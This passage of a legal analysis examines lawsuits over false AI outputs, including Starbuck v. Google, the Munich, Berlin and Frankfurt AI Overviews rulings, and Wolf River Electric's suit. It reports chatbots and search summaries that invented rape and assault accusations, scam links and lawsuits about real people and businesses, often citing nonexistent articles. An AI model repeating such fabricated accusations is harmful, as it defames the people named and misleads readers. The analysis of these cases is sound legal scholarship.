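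The next product, Gemma, runs on Google's Gemini technology. Between 14 and 21 August 2025 it produced claims that at least eight women had accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, and that he was at the Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021. From 26 August, Gemini, the successor to Bard, produced similar material, including a rape accusation and a 2001 assault conviction. The last output, which the complaint attributes only to "Google AI", was a claim that he had shot a man in the leg over a parking space.

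The accusers' names changed from one answer to the next. Most of the citations were to nonexistent articles, some attributed to real journalists. One real document, the report of the congressional committee on the Capitol riot, was cited although it does not mention Starbuck. It is unclear from the complaint whether any of the products had searched the web first, but no system can retrieve an article that does not exist. These answers are comparable to the made-up addresses discussed in *Marshall's Locksmith*.

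Starbuck sues over 22 statements, all from August to October 2025. None came from Bard, although Claims Journal reported that the case was about Bard's output. Bard's earlier output matters because Starbuck's complaints about it alerted Google. On the day he discovered the Spencer claims, he posted about them on X and tagged Google's chief executive and one of its chief scientists. A Google employee contacted him that day and took details. In February 2024 he posted again, and the employee wrote to him that she had tried to help and had resigned. His lawyers sent Google letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receiving correspondence. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter.

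Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had misused developer tools to induce the false answers, had not disclosed his prompts and had not named anyone who believed the output, according to Particle.news' *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs*. The prompts could matter a great deal, because if Starbuck coaxed the accusations out of a model intended for developers and was the only person who read them, nothing was published to a third party.

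### What the Delaware court decided, and what it left open

Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss in full on 24 July 2026. On such a motion, the judge has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, and in Delaware the claim survives if success is "reasonably conceivable", a lower bar than the plausibility that federal courts require. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, stressed that success need only be possible, not probable. She did not find that Google had defamed anyone. Google had agreed to assume, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams did not mention Section 230 in her opinion.

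To show publication, Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received the statements. He also described two strangers, one who said that a member of her mothers' group had pulled up a Google AI "biography" containing assault allegations, and another who believed Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name the strangers yet. Starbuck's largest figure for recipients came from Gemini output stating that Gemini had delivered false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

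Google pointed out that Starbuck contradicted himself by asking the court to believe this figure while complaining that the same system constantly makes things up. Adams replied that rejecting it would mean inferring that the AI never told the truth, and she could not draw inferences in Google's favor at this stage. The figure is close to worthless as evidence. A language model generates a number for its own users the same way it generates a number of accusers, and nothing in the complaint suggests that Gemini could see Google's records. The next step is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, so those records can now settle the question.

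Google also relied on *Walters*. Adams distinguished it mainly because Judge Cason had ruled after discovery, with the conversation and the warnings in evidence. The Delaware court did not yet have evidence of which warnings Google displayed, how prominently, or to whom, and Adams refused to accept Google's account without it. She added that Delaware law does not require a plaintiff to prove that the recipient *believed* the statement, only that a recipient would understand its defamatory nature. Google may therefore be unable to use half of the reasoning that defeated Walters on meaning.

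Adams accepted the allegations about the posts on X, the lawyers' letters, the invented sources, and a further "admission" by Gemini as sufficient for actual malice for now. In that "admission", Gemini described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called this last theory sensational but would not disregard it before discovery. The theory has the same defect as the user figure, since it relies on text a model generated, in this case about its makers' motives.

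The letters are better evidence, but neither side had given them to the court. Adams reasoned that they might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for the system, who then did nothing. That is possible, but the letters predate all 22 outputs, and the accusations kept changing. Starbuck will need to show that the earlier falsehoods were similar enough for Google to have foreseen the later ones.

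Delaware and Tennessee law differ on damages. Delaware presumes harm from some kinds of accusation, while Tennessee, whose law Google wanted to apply, requires proof of harm. Adams did not have to choose between them, because Tennessee counts emotional distress as harm and Starbuck had alleged that he feared for his family's safety amid death threats. No later ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

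The developer-tool argument remains unresolved because Adams grouped all the products together as "Google AI" and treated the complaint about manipulated prompts as a factual dispute for later. Evidence that a model was offered only to developers could still help Google, because such a model has fewer readers and a developer testing it has more reason to expect nonsense than someone checking a stranger's reputation. That evidence would not help with anything the woman in the mothers' group read in an ordinary consumer product.

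### Whose knowledge counts

Actual malice is a state of mind, and a language model does not have one in the sense that defamation law requires. OpenAI made this point in a footnote, suggesting that a plaintiff was highly unlikely ever to prove actual malice over "a computer output". The usual test is what the writer knew when writing, but with a chatbot, no person wrote the sentence or read it before the user did.

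Monroe answered that this would let a company release a machine that produces lies and escape liability because it had removed the humans. His complaint is fair, but it does not show that anyone knew the statement was false. The better reply starts from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 Supreme Court decision that created the actual malice rule. The Court looked to the state of mind of the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication. For a chatbot, those could be the people who decide what the system may output and what happens after a complaint. Adams would not rule out that Google's legal department was among them, since managing such a system is "certainly a team effort".

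Notice is therefore more useful against a chatbot than against a newspaper. A complaint usually reaches a newspaper after the article is out, too late to prove what the reporter knew when writing it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so if it repeats an accusation after someone has complained, the company has published that answer with the complaint already on file.

The harder case is when a chatbot's operator has been told about one false claim and the chatbot then makes a different one about the same person. Google could know that Starbuck had no connection with Richard Spencer without knowing whether he had shot someone in Nashville. But Starbuck alleges that Google knew its models had repeatedly invented serious wrongdoing by him and cited imaginary articles to support it, which is more specific than knowing that chatbots make mistakes. An editor whose reporter had done that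 several times would be reckless to print the reporter's next story about the same man unchecked. The most important question that *Starbuck* could resolve is probably whether a jury may reason the same way about a model. The question did not arise in *Walters*, because Walters did not notify OpenAI before he sued.

### Blocking a name after a complaint

A company can respond to such a complaint by stopping its system from displaying the person's name. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". The same happened with a few other names, including that of Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

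The answer stopped abruptly, as it would if a separate program were checking the text for a forbidden string, which suggested a filter outside the model rather than a refusal by the model. Such a filter is cruder than a classifier that scores the meaning of the output, but it takes little computing power and reliably blocks any accusation that uses the name.

The filter does not change the model's tendency to invent things. A misspelling or a description such as the person's job title may get past it, and it has no effect in other products built on the same model unless the operator installs it there too. A filter on "Brian Hood" also blocks the true account of him as a whistleblower along with the false one, and it affects every other Brian Hood. The first name to attract public attention was "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Until OpenAI restored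 the name, ChatGPT could not complete an answer about any of the many people called David Mayer.

Walters's negligence claim failed because he could not identify what a careful operator would have done. Such filters help a later plaintiff do so. That plaintiff can argue that a careful operator, once told that its system is inventing crimes about a named person, can at least block the name, and that a leading company seems to have done so. Monroe began to make this argument when he told the Georgia court that OpenAI's witness would not say whether the company had taken any step to prevent a repetition about Walters. But there had been no earlier complaint and no repetition, so a filter could have prevented little.

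Ignoring specific notice when a workable filter was available would be good evidence of negligence, which is all that most private plaintiffs need to prove. It is weaker evidence of actual malice, because a company may have legitimate reasons for leaving a name unblocked. Starbuck campaigns publicly against the diversity policies of large companies, so people have good reason to ask a chatbot about him. If operators had to block a name whenever someone complained, politicians and activists could remove themselves from AI answers by sending a letter. A narrower filter could block only answers that combine the name with an accusation of crime, but it would also suppress true reports about people with criminal records. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no rule requiring that explanation in a complaint, but Starbuck will need one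 at trial.

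## The Munich ruling: a search summary that said more than its sources

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that the search engine generates from web pages and places above the ordinary results, with icons that link to those pages. Readers can therefore compare a summary with its sources. Nobody could do that with what ChatGPT wrote about Mark Walters, which had no real page behind it, or with what Google's models wrote about Robby Starbuck, which had hardly any. On 28 May 2026, one of Munich's two regional courts ordered Google to stop making a series of claims about two publishers that had appeared in AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). It held that the claims were Google's own statements and that Google was a direct infringer. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but does not say the same of the theory of liability.

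### Two publishers and other firms' subscription traps

The first plaintiff is a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) when someone typed the shop's name.

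On 20 January 2026, that search produced an overview beginning, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". LG München I reproduces images of the text, which got GeraMond's name wrong and linked the shop to subscription traps, with two other firms, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, in brackets. The overview stated that the company often changed its names and web addresses. A list headed "Characteristics of the alleged scam" included customers who had subscribed without realising it, digital content that stayed locked after payment, and unanswered letters. The overview's advice included objecting to payment demands by registered letter. A second, shorter overview on 26 January described Verlagshaus24 as "also known as Medienverlag24" and mentioned bills for "Premium Gold packages" after supposed phone calls that many people could not remember.

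The publishers had nothing to do with either firm. They submitted an affidavit saying so, and Google offered no specific evidence against it. According to PPC Land, the affidavit came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association. The first source cited in both overviews was a law firm's warning about someone else. The story of the phone calls and surprise bills evidently came from that article, which did not mention the publishers. None of the other linked pages connected them with the two firms either.

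The court did not investigate how the mix-up happened. Similar names are a plausible cause, because a system searching for pages about Verlagshaus24 and scams could easily retrieve a warning about a company whose name sounds like it. The invented bakery answer went wrong in the same way.

On 2 February, the publishers' lawyer sent Google a letter and an email demanding that it stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, so the lawyer resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February, a search still produced a text that was similar in the important respects. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later overviews differed, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

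### Why the court attributed the summary to Google

Google argued that it was acting only as a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information. That would make it at most an indirect infringer, and under the Federal Court of Justice's 2018 ruling on search results, it would have to act only after being notified of an obvious violation. The Munich judges took their test from the same ruling and asked whether Google had merely made other people's pages findable or had adopted their content.

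The court decided that the search provider had adopted the content, and it considered the wording first. The overviews summarised and evaluated the search results in new words and in an order that none of the pages had used. The opening "Yes" affirmed the accusation in the query, which a list of links does not do. The headings and advice were also new.

The judges wrote that, "above all", the overviews contained statements that appeared in none of the search results. No linked page connected the publishers with the other firms or claimed that they kept switching between names. The court added that if Google had shown only search results, the law firm's article would hardly have appeared, and certainly not as the leading source for accusations against these publishers.

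Google also had to answer for the output because it had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. This reason is weak on its own, because Google also controls the algorithm that ranks ordinary search results, and the 2018 ruling did not make it the author of the pages it ranked. But once the AI has produced a new statement, control helps rule out the user and the law firm as its author, since neither had any say in how the model combined its material.

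The court found that the lenient rule for search engines did not fit, because it is based on the assumption that Google cannot verify pages written by strangers. To check an overview, the court reasoned, Google only has to compare the text with the pages the system used, if necessary through "control mechanisms", and can do so without contacting anyone. This is a check for unsupported statements, but the judges did not discuss how accurate it would be or what it would cost. Google said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but submitted no evidence.

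The 2018 ruling also protected search engines because people could not find their way around the internet without them. The Munich court accepted this reasoning for links but not for overviews, which it said may be convenient but are not necessary, since links already make the amount of data manageable. This is a reason to expect more care from Google, but it does not affect who wrote the overview, because authorship does not depend on whether a statement is necessary.

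Google could not rely on the 2013 autocomplete ruling either. The court reasoned that an autocomplete suggestion proposes a question, whereas the overview had formulated an answer.

### Links and the front-page reader

Google had a reasonable argument that a sensible user would not think it was vouching for these summaries, because the links show that the text is based on other people's pages. Users can also open the links to check, and Google's lawyers said at the hearing that people know they should not trust AI-generated information blindly.

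The court pointed out that this summary made claims that the linked pages did not, so the links could not show that those claims were someone else's. It also held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have found the truth with further research. German press law already applies this rule to the "front-page reader", who sees a headline at a newsstand and never opens the paper. If the headline makes a complete statement, the publisher is liable for it despite a correction on page five. Courts have extended the rule to online teasers. The overviews were also complete statements, and the judges saw nothing in them to suggest that the content might be unreliable, although the words "Overview with AI" appeared above the text.

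The judges added that Google was undermining its own product. Google described the overviews as useful, but they would be much less useful if everyone treated them as unreliable and had to read every linked page anyway.

The Georgia court in *Walters* had relied heavily on OpenAI's warnings, but it was asking what one well-informed editor would have believed after seeing them. The Munich court was asking about users in general. A more prominent warning might have helped Google a little in Munich, since the judges mentioned the lack of any sign of unreliability. But their remark about usefulness would count against a general notice under every overview. A note on a particular claim, stating that no source supports it, would be more likely to help.

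### The protection gap, notice and the hosting exemption

The court's last reason was that it considered it unacceptable for nobody to be liable to people like the publishers, which would be the result if Google were right. They could not sue the law firm, because its article never mentioned them, and Google would not have to act if it took a thorough investigation to establish that the statement was unlawful.

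This is a good argument against limiting Google's duty to obvious violations, but it does not quite prove that Google is a direct infringer. The court could have closed the gap by treating Google like review sites, which as indirect infringers must already investigate complaints even when their merits are not obvious. The case for direct infringement therefore depends more on the finding that the overviews contained new statements.

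The court suggested that Google might have to check an overview only after someone had pointed out that it could be unlawful. It did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. Google objected that the complaint showed no obvious violation, since Google could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other firms. The judges replied that Google could have compared the overview with its sources but had not done so even after the complaint, and they rejected any limit to obvious cases.

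An operator in Google's position therefore has to compare a contested summary with its sources once it receives a complaint, whether or not the error is obvious. Whether it is liable before the complaint remains unsettled. Direct infringers are normally liable without notice, but the autocomplete ruling still required notice. A company that finds a false overview about itself would be wise to complain before suing and to keep a copy of the text, which may change by the next day.

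The court held that the hosting exemption did not apply because Google was doing more than hosting when it generated the overviews. The exemption would not have prevented this order anyway, because it does not rule out injunctions. Its loss would matter more in a claim for damages, which the publishers did not bring in these proceedings and which would also require them to prove fault.

### What the publishers won and what they did not

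After attributing the overviews to Google, the court had to decide which statements were unlawful. German law protects opinions more than factual claims, and the court classified the line about "dubious business practices" as an opinion. Google still lost on that line because the opinion rested mainly on the false connection with the other firms.

The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not express anyone's conviction, and because they regarded the overviews mainly as a commercial service. Google was responsible for the statement as its speaker but received only part of a speaker's protection. This is consistent, because a company can be responsible for something it sells even if nobody there believes it. But the same reasoning would reduce protection just as much for a generated opinion with a sound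 factual basis, and a higher court may want to reconsider that.

The court required Google to show that the damaging factual claims were probably true. Google had customer complaints from review sites and forums about subscriptions paid for but not received, poor service, unjustified payment reminders, and changes to the publisher's name and web addresses. The court found that reviews by unknown users did not establish that the complaints were true, and that Google had not shown that anyone, or its AI, had checked them. It treated the claims as untrue for the purposes of the case. Because these were preliminary proceedings, the court decided on affidavits and documents, and evidence in a full trial could still change that result for some of the claims.

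The court refused two of the publishers' requests. The first was to ban the claim that they worked with a particular debt collection company. The judges did not consider this claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers' affidavit did not address it. The second was to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. According to the court, this sentence appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw.

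That seems to be a mistake. The last sentence of the 20 January overview, which the judgment reproduces, contains a warning to use extreme caution with Verlagshaus24 because this is "a known scam" that sells subscriptions dubiously and engages in debt collection. The court did not distinguish between the scam and the publisher, though one could argue that the sentence is grammatically about the scam. The practical effect was small. Each publisher had to bear 10 percent of the court costs, and Google the other 80 percent.

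Google also argued that the case was over because machine learning had revised the overview and the old text no longer appeared. The court accepted that the text had changed but still saw a risk of repetition, because by Google's own account nobody could be sure that the algorithms would not produce the same claims again. A formal promise to stop, with a contractual penalty for breaking it, would have removed the risk, but Google had not given one.

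This part of the ruling suits the technology, because a system that writes a new answer to each search can repeat an old error without anyone at the company making a new decision. The order allows a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and the court refused to limit the order to Germany.

### Would a faithful paraphrase have been Google's own?

If the overview had mentioned only the publishers' late deliveries and unanswered letters, exactly as customers had described them, its statements would have had sources. The court's remaining reasons for attributing the statements to Google would then have been mainly the overview's wording and structure, and Google's control of the system.

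The judgment suggests that an operator can be directly liable for independently reworking search results, even if it invents nothing. On the complaints that may have come from customer reviews, the court held that Google could not claim to have merely linked to other people's statements. Google had adopted them at least to the extent that it had used them to build its own sentences, which did not appear word for word in the reviews. Taken literally, that covers almost any paraphrase. *KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, also concludes that such reworking can lead to direct liability.

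There are good reasons for reading the passage more narrowly. The court had called the unsupported statements the most important point, and the overviews before it affirmed an accusation and told people what to do about it. If a summary accurately repeated a false complaint, there would be no gap in protection, because the publishers could pursue whoever had posted the complaint or the site that hosted it. The argument about checking would also lose its force, because comparing the summary with its source would show only that they match.

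A broad reading would also produce odd results. A review site that hosts a customer's complaint would generally have to investigate only when someone objected, while a search engine that accurately paraphrased the same complaint would be a direct infringer and might have to prove it true. Treating the search engine more strictly could still be fair if its summary doesn't attribute the claim to the customer. "The company ignores letters" is a stronger claim than "two reviewers say the company ignored their letters", and readers of the first may well think Google has established it. The 20 January overview left out the attribution in this way. The 26 January overview attributed some complaints to "many affected people", but the court based this part of its order on the earlier text, so it did not decide whether naming the source within the sentence would have helped.

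These judges would probably have treated a faithful summary as Google's own statement if it took the form of the Munich overviews, with a "Yes" at the top and advice at the bottom. The ruling gives a plaintiff much less support against a plain summary that attributes each claim to the person who made it.

### The appeal and other courts

Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). Its spokesperson told the broadcaster DW that the "vast majority" of overviews provide accurate information, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). Even if true, this does not answer a claim about two specific overviews. Google also said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" rather than how overviews work in general. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made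 it directly liable* notes that Google did not explain where it would draw that line. Google has a point if the invented connections were essential to the court's decision to attribute the overviews to it. If an overview's own words and structure are enough for attribution, there is no such line, because every overview has them.

No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The appeal goes to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and German law allows no further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in preliminary proceedings. The Federal Court of Justice could rule on AI Overviews only after full proceedings, in this dispute or another, which are likely to take years.

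German lawyers still consider the decision important. In September, ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing August 2026* (2026) called it "a ray of hope" for anyone an overview misrepresents. But a regional court's judgment does not bind other courts, and none appears to have adopted its reasoning. According to PPC Land, the Frankfurt regional court had accepted in principle in September 2025 that an incorrect overview could be unlawful. The surgeon who brought that case lost because the summary was not false. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court hearing a trademark case declined to treat an overview that largely kept to the search results as Google's own communication.

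## The Berlin ruling: a search summary that kept to its sources

The Berlin court also had to decide whether Google's AI summaries were Google's own content, but in this case nobody claimed that the summaries contained invented information. A perfume company objected to AI answers that named cheaper imitations of its scents. On 1 June 2026, LG Berlin II (2026), one of Berlin's two regional courts, rejected the company's application for a preliminary injunction and ordered it to pay the costs.

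### Asking for a scent twin

The company belongs to a perfume and cosmetics group that sells its brands through selected retailers. It wanted to stop Google from using those brands to lead people to "scent twins" (*Duftzwillinge*), or dupes, which imitate the smell of famous perfumes.

The case covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, a second feature in which users question the model directly and can ask follow-up questions. AI Mode also bases its answers on pages the search engine has found, and links to them. Someone who typed "name scent twins for me" got an explanation of the term, followed by a list of well-known examples and brands. Adding the name of one of the company's perfumes produced a list of sellers who imitated it, with links to their websites. For some searches, advertisements for the original perfumes and for dupes appeared directly above the overview, under the heading "Sponsored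 products".

The company argued that Google had developed and trained the AI, chosen which pages it drew on, placed the text above the ordinary results and not marked it as someone else's words. Google replied that it only summarised information from other people's websites, and that users could tell this from the links.

The company did not allege that the summaries misreported the linked pages. It wanted its brands kept out of the summaries whatever the source, so the judges had no reason to compare them with the pages sentence by sentence. They assumed that the summaries kept to their sources. SKW Schwarz reports that the court found a link behind each statement in the overview, but the judges mentioned only "numerous" links.

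### When a company "uses" a trademark

Under EU law, a trademark owner can forbid a mention of its brand only if the defendant *used* the mark. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, sets two conditions for use. First, the defendant must have acted and had direct or indirect control over the use, because only someone who can end the use can obey an order to stop. Second, the defendant must have used the mark in its own commercial communication, which means the mark must appear to outsiders to be part of how the company promotes its own goods, services or activities.

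This question is separate from who counts as the speaker. A magazine that publishes an article about scent twins is the speaker of the whole article, but it does not promote any perfume of its own by naming a famous one. Google could therefore have been the speaker of the AI answers and still won the trademark case.

The Berlin judges relied on two rulings by the Court of Justice about online companies. In *Google France* (2010), advertisers had paid Google to show their advertisements when people searched for certain trademarks. Google stored the trademarks and was paid, but the court held that only the advertisers had used them, because Google had merely created the technical conditions for that use. *Louboutin* (2022) concerned Amazon, which sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers. The court held that such a marketplace can itself be using the trademark in an outside seller's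 offer if a reasonably attentive user might think the marketplace is the seller. Users are more likely to think so if the marketplace displays all offers in the same way, puts its logo on them, and stores and ships the outside sellers' goods.

### A new format for search results

The Berlin court held that a reasonably well-informed and attentive user recognises the AI texts as a new format for search results. Such a user understands that the AI is summarising what the search found and does not expect Google to create content of its own, so Google did not have to distance itself from the text. The judges based this on the links, snippets and preview images and, for AI Overviews, also on their position above the ordinary results.

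The judges added that the same would apply even if the AI did not expressly refer to its source text. The links were therefore evidence of what users understand, not a condition of the ruling. The remark was unnecessary, since these answers did have links, and it fits poorly with the surrounding reasons. Without links, snippets or preview images, an AI Mode answer would have almost none of the features the judges relied on to show readers that it drew on other people's pages. The remark is more convincing if it means only that each sentence need not name its source as long as the links remain beside the text.

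### Who steers the answer

The judges also held that Google does not steer the content of an answer. In their view, the content depends on which information published by others fits the user's query, according to patterns the AI has recognised, and Google does not influence the choice of sources.

This is less convincing as a description of the technology. Google built the search engine that finds the pages, and the court notes in its own summary of the facts that the model follows the system's instructions for summarising those pages. Such instructions could affect how many sellers an answer names, or whether it calls their products "imitations" or "alternatives".

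The court also had to explain why the case differed from *Ortlieb I*, a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about a shopping site's internal search engine. That decision held that the site's operator had used a trademark, partly because it had selected the results through automated analysis of its customers' behaviour. Google also designed its own automated selection, so a better distinction is that Google does not sell perfume, while the operator in *Ortlieb I* had used brand names as keywords in its own commercial communication.

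The finding makes more sense if it means that Google did not steer answers towards particular brands or sellers. The company had offered no evidence that Google did.

### What could have changed the result

The judges discussed Google's advertisers several times. The perfume company claimed that Google profited when its AI sent users to dupe sellers who bought advertising, but it submitted nothing to suggest that the AI preferred those sellers' pages. The court reasoned that users expect a search engine to cover as much of the internet as possible and would be disappointed if it limited its sources to business partners or gave them priority. If Google's retrieval step did favour advertisers' pages, both main findings would be in doubt, because Google would be influencing the content and users would be wrong to see a neutral summary. A perfume company would have difficulty showing this because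 it cannot see from outside how Google's system weights pages.

The "Sponsored products" above the overview made no difference, because *Google France* had already established that a search engine does not use a trademark merely by taking money from advertisers who use it.

Money mattered more in the company's second claim, under unfair competition law. That claim failed because the company and Google did not compete and because Google had promoted the dupe sellers' business at most incidentally. The judges noted that the links in the AI texts were unpaid, the advertisements were separate from those texts, and Google took no share of the sales. They contrasted this with a hotel-review site that had linked its reviews to its own booking service and so competed with the hotels for bookings. Much of this reasoning would not apply if a provider earned a commission on links in its AI answers.

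A retailer's shopping assistant would be in a worse position than Google under trademark law. If it recommended the retailer's own stock and other sellers' dupes in one list, under the retailer's logo, and the retailer shipped both, users could easily think the retailer was selling the dupes itself, a situation close to the one in *Louboutin*.

The ruling also leaves open what Google must do after a complaint. The company had sent Google a warning letter, but it expressly told the court that its case was not about a failure to act on other people's infringements. Another trademark owner could make that argument, though it would probably have to identify the pages it wanted Google to leave out. The Berlin company avoided this by challenging every mention of its brands.

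### How far Berlin contradicts Munich

The main difference between the two cases is that the Munich overviews contained accusations found in none of the linked pages. The Berlin court reasoned that an answer depends "exclusively" on what third parties have published, which is not true of an invented accusation. A judge could therefore accept the Berlin reasoning and still hold Google responsible for the false connection between the Munich publishers and two dubious firms. The tone also differed. The Munich overviews confirmed a suspicion of fraud and gave advice on how to respond, while the Berlin texts explained a term and listed sellers.

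The legal questions explain more of the difference. The Munich publishers were defending their reputation, so it did not matter whether the overview promoted anything of Google's. The perfume company had to prove use in Google's own commercial communication, which would have been difficult even if every sentence had been Google's own.

For these reasons SKW Schwarz concludes that the rulings do not necessarily contradict each other, whereas The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes them as opposites. SKW Schwarz is right about the outcomes, but the courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges went beyond trademark law and held that Google had neither adopted the content nor visibly taken responsibility for it, applying almost exactly the same test as LG München I.

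The two courts therefore disagreed about how a reasonable user understands the same product. The Munich court described a user who receives a complete answer and has no particular reason to check it, while the Berlin court described one who knows that software has summarised other people's websites. Neither court cited a survey of users, and both descriptions are probably true of many people. Someone can know that an overview comes from websites and still rely on Google to have summarised them correctly.

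The two courts also disagreed about control. The Munich judges held Google responsible because only Google can influence its AI and the algorithms behind it, while the Berlin judges found that Google does not determine the content of an answer. Google controls the system without choosing each sentence, so the dispute is about which kind of control should count. Control of the system seems the better test for an order to stop, since the Berlin court explained that the control requirement exists because a defendant must be able to obey the order. Google could obey by filtering a brand name out of its AI answers, much as ChatGPT appears to have blocked the name "Brian Hood".

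Google's ability to block a name does not show that the Berlin court reached the wrong result. Google could presumably also have stopped advertisers from choosing trademarks as keywords, and it still won *Google France*. The stronger basis for the decision is that Google was not promoting perfumes as part of its own business. The court did not need to find that Google lacks influence over its answers to reach that conclusion.

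The disagreement will matter most when a summary accurately repeats a damaging claim from a web page. On the Berlin view, the summary is a search result and the claim remains the website's. A broad reading of the Munich judgment would make Google directly liable just for rewording the claim. The AI had presumably reworded its sources on scent twins too.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the operator's statement would encourage operators to suppress too much. The firm also cites an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which contains no presumption that providers are the authors of everything their models produce. The code is weak support because it is not binding, as Grünecker acknowledges, and because it covers who must label AI content, not who is liable for a false sentence. The warning about suppression is more persuasive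 for accurate summaries than for invented ones, because the public loses nothing when an operator removes a false claim that no source made.

### The Frankfurt case: reading the whole summary

A Frankfurt court had faced a different problem in September 2025, when one sentence of an AI Overview was misleading but the rest of the text explained it. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the overview for the query "penis enlargement" described the operation as cutting off the inner section of the penis and shifting it outward. In the standard operation, surgeons cut only the ligaments that hold the penis in place. A group of plastic surgeons applied for an injunction, arguing that the description would frighten patients away.

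The surgeons relied on competition law, which forbids a dominant company from unreasonably obstructing other businesses. The judges considered it entirely possible for a false AI Overview to do this, and they wanted particularly strict standards of accuracy for health information. But they rejected the application because they found that the overview, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false". Bullet points after the disputed sentence explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments.

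This is compatible with the Munich court's refusal to let Google rely on its links. The Frankfurt correction was in the overview itself, where readers would see it without opening another page. The Munich overviews had no such correction, and the rest of their text only added accusations. The Frankfurt approach is still generous to Google, because a reader who stopped after the first alarming sentence would have been misled.

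heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court left open whether the overview was Google's own statement. The judges expressed doubts about Google's claim that it could not influence the output. They also suggested that Google could not simply disclaim a "conglomerate" that its own technology had generated from other people's content. But they classified AI Overviews as "search results" when they considered the surgeons' claim that Google had breached the EU's Digital Markets Act by favouring a separate product of its own. A court can evidently treat an overview as a search result for one purpose without accepting that Google has no responsibility for its content.

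The Frankfurt court's remarks on evidence could help a trademark owner in a future case. According to PPC Land, the judges noted that the burden of proof may shift to the other side if that side knows the relevant facts or can easily find them. If a Berlin court took the same view, and a company produced some sign that Google's AI favours advertisers' pages, Google might have to explain whether it does.

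Vetrugno counts the Frankfurt ruling among several German rulings that he sees as converging on liability for operators. He overstates the agreement, because the Frankfurt court did not decide the attribution question and he does not mention the Berlin ruling. He also lists a decision of 12 May 2026 in which the Higher Regional Court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so Germany's highest civil court may consider responsibility for AI output in that case before any full proceedings over AI Overviews reach it.

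## Wolf River Electric v. Google: retrieval under Section 230

The German courts asked whether an AI Overview was Google's own content. American courts face much the same question under Section 230, but none appears to have answered it for a search summary. A lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Isanti, Minnesota, may give a court the opportunity. The company sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews that described it as the defendant in a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. Wolf River says the attorney general has never sued it.

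### Real lawsuits against other companies

Employees discovered the claim on about 2 September 2024, according to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes the complaint. One overview began, "According to recent news reports, Wolf River Electric is currently facing a lawsuit", and listed misleading promises about savings, high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. Autocomplete suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit update today" that produced other versions. In one, the attorney general had sued in April 2022, and in another, in March 2024. A third mentioned consent judgments that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. Some versions encouraged readers to complain to the attorney general's office, and Wolf River alleges that several customers did.

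The lawsuits existed, but the attorney general had filed them against other companies. In 2022 he sued a group of solar sellers and lenders, and in March 2024 he sued four lenders over $35 million in allegedly hidden fees. Wolf River installs solar panels and does not lend money.

The first overview in the complaint cited four pages. Two of them, the attorney general's announcement of the 2022 lawsuit and a radio station's report about it, do not mention Wolf River. The third is a customer's review of Wolf River on Angie's List, which does not mention a lawsuit. The fourth is a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about homeowners who had paid large hidden fees. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that none of the sources mentioned Wolf River, but this article does. Google's search results show a line from it about a man who "reached out to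 Wolf River Electric" because the company advertised heavily on his favourite radio station, and another about the attorney general's case against the lenders. In the complaint, Wolf River's lawyer denies that the article reports a lawsuit against the company, but does not deny that it mentions the company.

The article probably contributed to later versions of the mistake, since it mentions Wolf River close to a real lawsuit over hidden fees. But Google's results date the article to 8 November, so it cannot explain what employees found in September 2024. The overview that cites the article must also be later than September, so that overview does not show what customers saw when the problem began.

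The only warning appeared at the bottom of the text, after the reader clicked "Show more". It read, "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." Someone choosing a solar installer is not looking for legal advice and would have little reason to apply the warning to the claim about the lawsuit.

### The losses and the return to state court

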